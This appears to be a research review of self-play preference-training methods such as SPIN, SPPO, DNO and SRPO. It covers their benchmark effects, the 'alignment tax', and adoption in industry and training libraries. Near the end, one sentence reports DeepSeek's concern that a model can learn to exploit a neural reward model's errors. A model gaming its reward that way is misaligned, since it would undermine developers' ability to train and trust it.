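| Training data | Number of examples | Truthfulness | Factuality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 2) | – | 56.6 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 47.6 |
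| FalseQA prompts only | 2,339 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| UltraChat prompts only | 9,929 | 59.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 |

Training on the TruthfulQA prompts alone did not raise the truthfulness score, perhaps because 811 examples were too few to change the model much. But training on 9,929 prompts from UltraChat, an unrelated source, raised the score by 3.3 points. The original SPIN experiment also drew its prompts from UltraChat rather than UltraFeedback, and its TruthfulQA score rose by 11.17 points.

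A more likely cause is a change in how the models respond to dubious claims. Many TruthfulQA questions encourage agreement with a popular belief, and preference training tends to favour answering carefully over confidently repeating it. Rosset and colleagues give examples in which DNO handles presumptuous questions better. A more careful model would assign lower probabilities to the false answers and so score higher on MC2. The Tulu 2 results fit this explanation, since truthfulness rose by 12.7 points on the full collection while factuality did not improve. However, none of these experiments separated the effect of caution from that of better knowledge of the topics.

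Preference training does not always raise the score, either. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), ordinary DPO barely changed Qwen2.5-14B's MC2 score (from 0.357 to 0.362) and lowered its MC1 score from 0.500 to 0.472. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the single true option the highest probability. A variant of DPO designed to favour factual answers raised MC2 to 0.531 and MC1 to 0.585. The result evidently depends more on what the preference pairs reward than on preference training itself.

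A better multiple-choice score also does not guarantee fewer made-up facts in ordinary answers. In one example from the SPIN paper, the question is about economic growth in Horsham, a town in England. The reference answer contains a disclaimer about having no access to current data. After three rounds of SPIN, the model began with a similar disclaimer but then forecast growth of 2.3% a year, citing a 2019 PwC report. One example proves little, and the figure could be real, but TruthfulQA would not detect this kind of mistake.

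### Why did GSM8K rise for SPIN and fall for DNO?

The scores by round show that the falls were not all of the same kind.

| GSM8K score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 | 75.44 | 75.13 | 74.91 | – |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 41.93 | 43.82 | 44.35 | 42.68 | – |
| Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO | 41.93 | 40.33 | 39.95 | 32.30 | – |
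| Wu and colleagues' IPO | 41.93 | 43.75 | 39.20 | 37.45 | – |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 | 63.5 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 54.2 | – |
| Rosset and colleagues' SPIN version | 63.5 | – | – | 44.8 | – |
| Original SPIN, Zephyr | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |

The results differ most between the two versions of SPIN, although both always count the reference answer as the winner. The original raised Zephyr's score by 12.21 points, while Rosset and colleagues' version lowered Orca-2.5's by 18.7 points.

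The base model probably explains much of the contrast. Zephyr started at only 26.76% on GSM8K, and ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 33.43%, more than half of SPIN's gain. Applying DPO to the final SPIN model then lowered GSM8K from 38.97% to 37.98%, even though TruthfulQA rose by another five points. Zephyr's gain looks like the recovery of a skill that its first fine-tuning had partly hidden, as the rerun of SPIN suggested for instruction following. Orca-2.5 started with a higher score, so it had less to recover and could lose more. A high starting score does not always lead to a large loss, however, since Llama-3 started at 75.89% and lost less than a point under SPPO.

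The reference answers also differed. Orca-2.5 was trained towards GPT-4 Turbo's answers, whose style was less familiar to it than the style of Zephyr's reference answers was to Zephyr. Its training updates may also have been larger. Rosset and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for most of their experiments, while SPPO and the original SPIN used 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less. A rate a hundred times higher could easily damage abilities that the training prompts seldom exercise. Nobody tested this by rerunning DNO or SPIN at several rates and comparing the GSM8K scores.

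Answer format could raise or lower a model's score without any change in its ability to calculate. The software expects the final number in the form shown in the five worked examples, so a model can gain points by following the examples more closely, or lose points on correct solutions by drifting towards a conversational style. Counting the correct solutions that the software rejected would show how much this matters, but the published scores do not separate them from wrong ones.

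Rosset and colleagues also suggest that their SPIN version did poorly because it always named GPT-4 Turbo's answer the winner, which produces misleading pairs whenever the small model's answer is better. *When Data is the Algorithm* provides some indirect support, as removing pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks. But misleading pairs cannot fully explain the results. The original SPIN used the same automatic rule and gained on GSM8K, while DNO had GPT-4 Turbo rate every answer and still lost 9.3 points.

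### The alignment tax

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard averages of DPO, IPO and SPPO all declined after the first or second round on Mistral. They suggest this may be an "alignment tax" (Askell et al., 2021), a loss of general ability that can come with training on preferences. They propose adding high-quality example answers as a remedy, but did not test this.

The term describes the loss without explaining it. Training on chat preferences can harm arithmetic but does not always do so, and the size of the loss varied a great deal. With the same starting model, prompts and oracle, the final GSM8K scores were 42.68 for SPPO, 37.45 for IPO and 32.30 for DPO. If learning PairRM's preferences lowered arithmetic scores by a fixed amount, the three methods should have scored about the same. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), preference training on UltraFeedback raised GSM8K scores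 by 3.7, 7.4 and 3.8 points with three different algorithms. Tulu 2's reasoning score also rose.

Wu and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing one possible cause, the loss function. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response along with the rejected one, so it may also suppress correct steps in a solution. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which is meant to prevent this. Its lead of more than ten points over DPO on GSM8K fits this explanation and is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. But the lead comes from one run of each method, with settings chosen by PairRM, and Snorkel's DPO model scored 36.77. SPPO also scored higher than DPO on GSM8K in the comparison of DPO variants over five seeds, but the margin was much smaller and not statistically significant.

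The oracle may also reward clear explanations even when the result is wrong. A model as small as PairRM is unlikely to check calculations reliably. But DNO used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much better at math, and lost far more on GSM8K than SPPO did. A weak oracle may contribute to the problem, but it cannot explain that difference.

Longer answers also seem to explain only part of the decline. DNO's GSM8K score fell 9.3 points in total, 6.3 of them in the first round, when its answers to the training prompts became about four times as long. In the next round their length nearly halved, but the score fell by another point. However, the model's GSM8K answers may have differed in length from its answers to the training prompts.

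One of Wu and colleagues' own examples, though only a single case, shows how further training can muddle an argument. The prompt gives a dialogue and asks for a code for the relationship between two people, with 2 meaning parent and child. After the first two rounds, the Mistral model correctly described the relationship in a few sentences but did not give the code. After the third, it gave the correct code, but its answer was much longer and also claimed that the two people were unrelated. Software that checks only the code would count this as progress, though a reader would probably find the answer confusing.

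Knowledge scores are easier to explain. SPPO trains on the model's own answers, so it can make the model more likely to state a fact it has already learned, but has no direct way to teach it a new one. DNO does add answers from a stronger model, but its 60,000 chat prompts cover little of the material in MMLU. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, factuality scores stayed between 55.2 and 55.5 regardless of which part of UltraFeedback the model trained on or whether the answers came from strong, middling or weak models. This is good evidence that preference training of this kind rarely changes a model's factual knowledge, although it does not prove why.

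### DNO and answer options

Rosset and colleagues did not expect DNO to reduce reasoning scores. They describe the result as a slight gain on tests such as ARC and HellaSwag, where the earlier Self-Rewarding model had declined, but they don't mention the fall on GSM8K when discussing that gain. They also caution that the leaderboard is a poor match for their training, because it is scored on the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, whereas DNO trains a model to write full responses.

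This is a fair objection to using the leaderboard to measure chat quality, but it does not explain the loss. DNO declined only on GSM8K, which has no answer options, and improved on all five tests that compare answer options. The mismatch could still matter if DNO's conversational style kept the software from correctly identifying the final number.

The fall was also measured only in DNO's smaller run, because the leaderboard results cover only the training on UltraFeedback. The larger run, which produced the 33% win rate, included prompts from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems. Those prompts might have protected the model's arithmetic, but neither the smaller run nor the independent re-implementation, which included no standard benchmarks, can show whether they did.

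### Training on problems with known answers

Besides chat prompts, training can use problems with known answers. A program can then check the results, so training no longer has to depend on a judge's taste. MATH scores rose by 19 points with the SPPO recipe in verl, so the method can at least accompany a large improvement on such problems.

That is a much larger change than any SPPO produced on GSM8K after chat training, and the most obvious difference is that the model practised mathematics. This suggests that SPPO's loss doesn't itself prevent better arithmetic, but the comparison is loose because the base model, the test and the amount of training all differ. To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers would have to train the same model on the same problems with SPPO, iterative DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, then test all three versions on problems from another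 source.

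## Have developers of leading models adopted these methods?

Judging by their published reports, developers of leading models have not trained a released model with SPIN, SPPO or DNO. Of eleven reports from major developers, only Cohere's on Command A names an objective derived from a game, and it belongs to a different method. But several developers do use parts of these methods, such as generating new answers with the current model and having a strong model compare them.

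This answer is more certain for some developers than for others. Companies that release their models' weights publicly often publish the training recipe too, including the loss function. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about the safety and abilities of their closed models but rarely name the loss, so they could have used these methods without reporting it. Even open reports describe the final recipe and leave out most failed trials, so a team may have tried SPPO, seen no benefit and never mentioned it.

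### The published recipes

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning alongside preference training, often using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In mathematics and code, a program can usually check the result. For open-ended requests, the reward still has to come from a person or model that judges quality, and a self-play preference method could be used for these requests.

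The table shows how developers handled that part of training, with the newest reports first. Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and Moonshot AI is the company that develops the Kimi models.

| Model and developer | Year | Preference stage | Game-based method named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, Mistral AI | 2026 | Online DPO, with a pairwise reward model | No |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA | 2025 | GRPO, with a reward model that compares answers in pairs | No |
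| DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek | 2025 | GRPO, with a reward model that applies written criteria | No |
| OLMo 3, Ai2 | 2025 | DPO, followed by reinforcement learning | No |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI | 2025 | Reinforcement learning, with the model comparing its own answers | No |
| Qwen3, Alibaba | 2025 | Reinforcement learning, with rules and reward models | No |
| Command A, Cohere | 2025 | SRPO, alternating with online reinforcement learning | Yes, SRPO |
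| Gemma 3, Google | 2025 | Reinforcement learning based on BOND, WARM and WARP | No |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 2024 | Two rounds of DPO | No |
| Tülu 3, Ai2 | 2024 | Length-normalised DPO | No |
| Llama 3, Meta | 2024 | Six rounds of training with DPO | No |

Five of the eleven recipes use some form of DPO and another five rely on reinforcement learning. Developers may have changed their methods in later models.

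Meta's recipe for Llama 3 resembles iterative DPO with human annotators providing the preferences. Over six rounds, annotators compared answers from recent models. Meta used their choices to fit a reward model, fine-tuned the language model on the best of several sampled answers, and then applied DPO. It chose DPO over PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, because DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions.

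DNO came from Microsoft's own research division. For the second DPO round of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, Microsoft collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, and GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better. This is close to a single round of DNO's practical recipe, but Microsoft calls it DPO and did not repeat the step with new answers from the improved model. Phi-4 is therefore better evidence for DNO's way of building pairs than for self-play.

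Ai2 adopted a smaller idea from the research literature. Tülu 3 uses a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. This offsets the extra weight that ordinary DPO gives to long answers. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* traces the change to an ablation in an appendix of the SimPO paper. It was probably easy to adopt because it requires only a small change to existing code.

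For OLMo 3, Ai2 paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one and generally counted the large model's answer as the winner. As in SPIN, the source of each answer determined which one won, so these pairs needed no oracle. But this was not self-play, because the losing answers did not come from the model being trained.

Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3 is named after a Google model, but Wu and colleagues, not Google, trained and released it in June 2024, with a reported length-controlled win rate of 53.27%. Google's own recipe for Gemma 3 includes BOND, which trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own samples. BOND is therefore closer to self-play than offline DPO is, but it uses a reward model to rank the samples and does not seek a Nash equilibrium.

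### Command A and SRPO

Cohere's Command A is the clearest exception. Its final training phase included Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), which Cohere's own researchers introduced in 2024. Apart from penalties that keep both players close to a reference model, the objective is

$$
\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi^\dagger}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y_2\sim\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x,y_1)}\left[P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)\right]
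$$

The first player π writes an answer *y*₁. The second player π† reads it and tries to write a better answer *y*₂. The first player aims to leave as little room for improvement as possible.

This is a real two-player objective, but unlike in the game behind SPPO and DNO, the second player sees the first player's answer. If three answers beat each other in a circle and the penalties are removed, SRPO's second player can always reply with the one that beats the first player's. In the SPPO and DNO game, neither player sees the other's answer, so no opponent has an advantage over an even mixture of the three.

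The training procedure differs even more. SRPO converts the two-player problem into a single loss that can be minimised on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model or new samples. Cohere alternated this offline stage with an online reinforcement-learning method called Contrastive Policy Gradient. Command A therefore shows that a major developer found a game-derived loss worth using, but it was not trained through repeated rounds of self-play. Its final scores also reflect many other training stages, so they cannot show how much SRPO contributed.

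### Comparisons as rewards

Several newer recipes resemble self-play because a model compares the current policy's answers, but comparisons alone do not make a method game-based. SPPO and DNO are game-based because they aim for a Nash equilibrium. In other recipes, a pairwise reward model may just be a convenient way to get a score, since choosing the better of two answers is often easier than grading one in isolation.

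NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano using a reward model that compares each answer in a group with the next one, and the last with the first. The results become rewards for GRPO. For 16 answers, this takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length within each group, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of judge models. For Ministral 3, Mistral AI uses a pairwise reward model to choose between two answers and then trains with online DPO. Neither company describes the goal of this training as reaching an equilibrium.

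Kimi K2 comes closer to SPPO. For open-ended tasks, the model acts as its own critic and compares its answers in pairs against written criteria. To limit the risk that the critic drifts, Moonshot AI keeps training it on tasks with checkable results. The loss for an answer *y*ᵢ with reward *r*ᵢ is

$$
\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2
$$

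where r̄ is the average reward in the group, π_old is the model that wrote the answers, and τ controls how far the model moves.

If the reward is each answer's win rate within its group, then r̄ is one half, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. Dividing the expression inside the brackets by τ gives the error that SPPO squares, with the opposite sign and η = 1/τ. So under this assumption the two losses differ only by a constant factor.

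This mathematical resemblance does not mean that Moonshot AI adopted SPPO. The company derives its loss from ordinary reward maximisation with a penalty for changing the model too much, and it uses the same loss when a program checks the answers. It also samples new answers far more often than SPPO, which does so in three rounds. Still, searching technical reports for "SPPO" would miss a nearly identical training step. The practice of rewarding answers for beating the model's other attempts seems to have spread more widely than the game-theoretic methods.

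### SPIN in NVIDIA's libraries

Support in a training library makes a method easy to try, but it doesn't show that developers use it. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA library with built-in support for SPIN, PPO, DPO and SteerLM, NVIDIA's own method. The paper demonstrates PPO on Llama 3.1 405B with 1,008 GPUs, but tests SPIN only on a 7-billion-parameter model.

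That test is also another rerun of SPIN. The team started from the base version of Mistral-7B and trained for a single round on a random subset of 50,000 UltraChat examples. Its MT-Bench score is best read beside the library's other results and the published scores that the team used for comparison:

| Training of Mistral-7B | Who ran it | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Zephyr's developers | 6.64 |
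| Supervised fine-tuning | Shen and colleagues | 6.77 |
| SPIN, three rounds | Chen and colleagues | 6.78 |
| SPIN, one round | Shen and colleagues | 7.04 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Zephyr's developers | 7.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Shen and colleagues | 7.60 |

Shen and colleagues compare their SPIN score of 7.04 with the published fine-tuning score of 6.64, a lead of 0.40. Their own fine-tuned model scored 6.77, so the lead within the same library is only 0.27. A difference of that size could be due to chance on a test with 80 questions. DPO scored 0.56 points higher than SPIN in the same library, but it had the advantage of UltraFeedback's preference data and a separate fine-tuning stage.

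The result still favours SPIN, since one round did at least as well as fine-tuning, but the run isn't a close replication. The original method starts from a fine-tuned model, and the new run also replaced the optimiser. The team describes the training as one full epoch, but the stated 400 steps of 64 examples cover only about half of the 50,000 examples.

NVIDIA's later library, NeMo RL, does not appear to have kept SPIN. *Algorithms*, the library's overview of supported training methods, includes PPO, DPO, supervised fine-tuning, distillation, reward modelling, and GRPO with two of its relatives. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had used NeMo RL to post-train Nemotron-3-Super, and it published a guide to the full reinforcement-learning recipe. A library's support for a method does not establish that NVIDIA used it for a particular model. The older library, NeMo-Aligner, supported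 both SPIN and the training of Nemotron-4 340B, but for that model NVIDIA named DPO and a related method, Reward-aware Preference Optimization.

### SPIN and SPPO in verl

Besides its SPPO recipe, verl has one for SPIN, but it leaves out SPIN's defining rule that the dataset's reference answer is automatically preferred over the model's own. According to verl's description, the model instead writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a rule-based check picks the better ones, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with an online DPO loss.

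The recipe's developers connect this change to a suggestion in the SPIN paper that the target answers could change during training, which would let a model improve beyond its original references. But the recipe is better described as online DPO with checkable answers than as SPIN, so despite its name, it isn't an adoption of the original method.

verl also still documents the SPPO recipe. In January 2026, verl moved its recipes out of the main code into a separate repository. This keeps them available, but they are not part of the core library that most users install.

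### SPPO and Nash-MD in Hugging Face's TRL

Hugging Face's TRL is the most widely used of these libraries, judging by downloads. The company's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month and more than 75 training methods. Because the library includes so many methods, the inclusion of any one is weak evidence of demand for it.

TRL offers SPPO as a loss option called "sppo_hard". According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide, this option approximates the method by giving every winner a probability of 1 and every loser a probability of 0. With the recommended settings, every winner gets a target of 500, whereas the original method sets a target of 240 for an estimated win rate of 0.74 and 20 for one of 0.52. The approximation therefore discards information about how clear each win was, which worsens the problem of overconfident verdicts on similar answers.

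The "sppo_hard" option implements only the loss. Users must supply the preference pairs, so they have to sample the answers, run the oracle and repeat the rounds themselves. Training once on an existing dataset with this option is not self-play.

TRL also includes Nash-MD, a game-based method that Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Training compares the model's answer with one from a mixture of the current model and a fixed reference model. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* shows that TRL included the method by version 0.11.1. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that developers later moved it to the library's experimental section, where the interface can change without notice. Hugging Face's 2026 overview, *TRL*, still lists it as experimental.

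The move is weak evidence against game-based methods in particular, because Hugging Face also moved online DPO and PPO to the experimental section. It says it promotes methods to the stable section based on how much people use them relative to the work of maintaining them. Its candidates for promotion included the preference method KTO and several forms of distillation, but not Nash-MD. This suggests limited demand for Nash-MD, although Hugging Face did not publish usage figures for individual methods.

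The trainer's current form also undermines one reason for using a game, which is to handle circular preferences. The example in Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* uses a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so its preferences cannot be circular. The trainer's listed settings include no option for a model that compares two answers directly. Hugging Face once built a common interface for such models but writes that it "was never really used".

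### Why has uptake been limited?

Developers do not always explain why they chose a method, and they say little about the methods they passed over. The reasons for the limited uptake of SPIN, SPPO and DNO therefore mostly have to be inferred.

The cost of oracle calls is a plausible reason for DNO's apparent lack of adoption, since its largest run cost roughly $240,000 before training. But cost cannot explain the cases of SPPO, whose oracle is far smaller than the model being trained, or SPIN, which has no oracle. Large developers also spend heavily on human annotation and reinforcement learning, so even DNO's cost may not have been decisive.

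The small and uncertain advantage over iterative DPO is a better explanation. A developer with a working DPO pipeline would have to tune a new loss, check it for side effects and maintain the code for a gain that might disappear in the next run. Tülu 3's use of length normalisation shows that developers will adopt a new idea when it takes little work to add and solves a familiar problem.

SPIN and DNO are also less useful to developers at the frontier, because SPIN cannot take a model beyond its reference answers and DNO's published results depend on a stronger teacher. Both methods can help a team trying to catch up, but a company that already has one of the strongest models may have no better teacher to learn from. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, which complicates rivals' use of GPT-4 Turbo in DNO, though the independent re-implementation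 showed that another model could take its place. SPPO avoids these problems because it needs only a model that can compare answers.

The move to reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably mattered most. Hugging Face describes a shift from PPO to DPO and then to methods such as GRPO, which often use programs instead of learned reward models. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1 because a model can learn to exploit their errors during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra resources. The same objections apply to a preference oracle.

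DeepSeek still used human preferences to train R1. According to Hugging Face's summary, DeepSeek started with a small set of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic. It next fine-tuned the model on 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 general ones, and used human preferences in a final round of reinforcement learning. The methods from 2024 were designed for preference training, which had become only one of several stages.

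There is also no mathematical reason to use a game when answers can be checked. Suppose one of four answers is correct, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, and two correct or two wrong answers tie. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie, the correct answer has a win rate of 0.875 and each wrong answer has a win rate of 0.375, which are 0.375 above and 0.125 below one half. If a program instead gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.25, and the scores are 0.75 above and 0.25 below it. The game's signal is exactly half the ordinary one for any number of correct answers, so a developer who already trains against the group average gains no new information from the comparisons.
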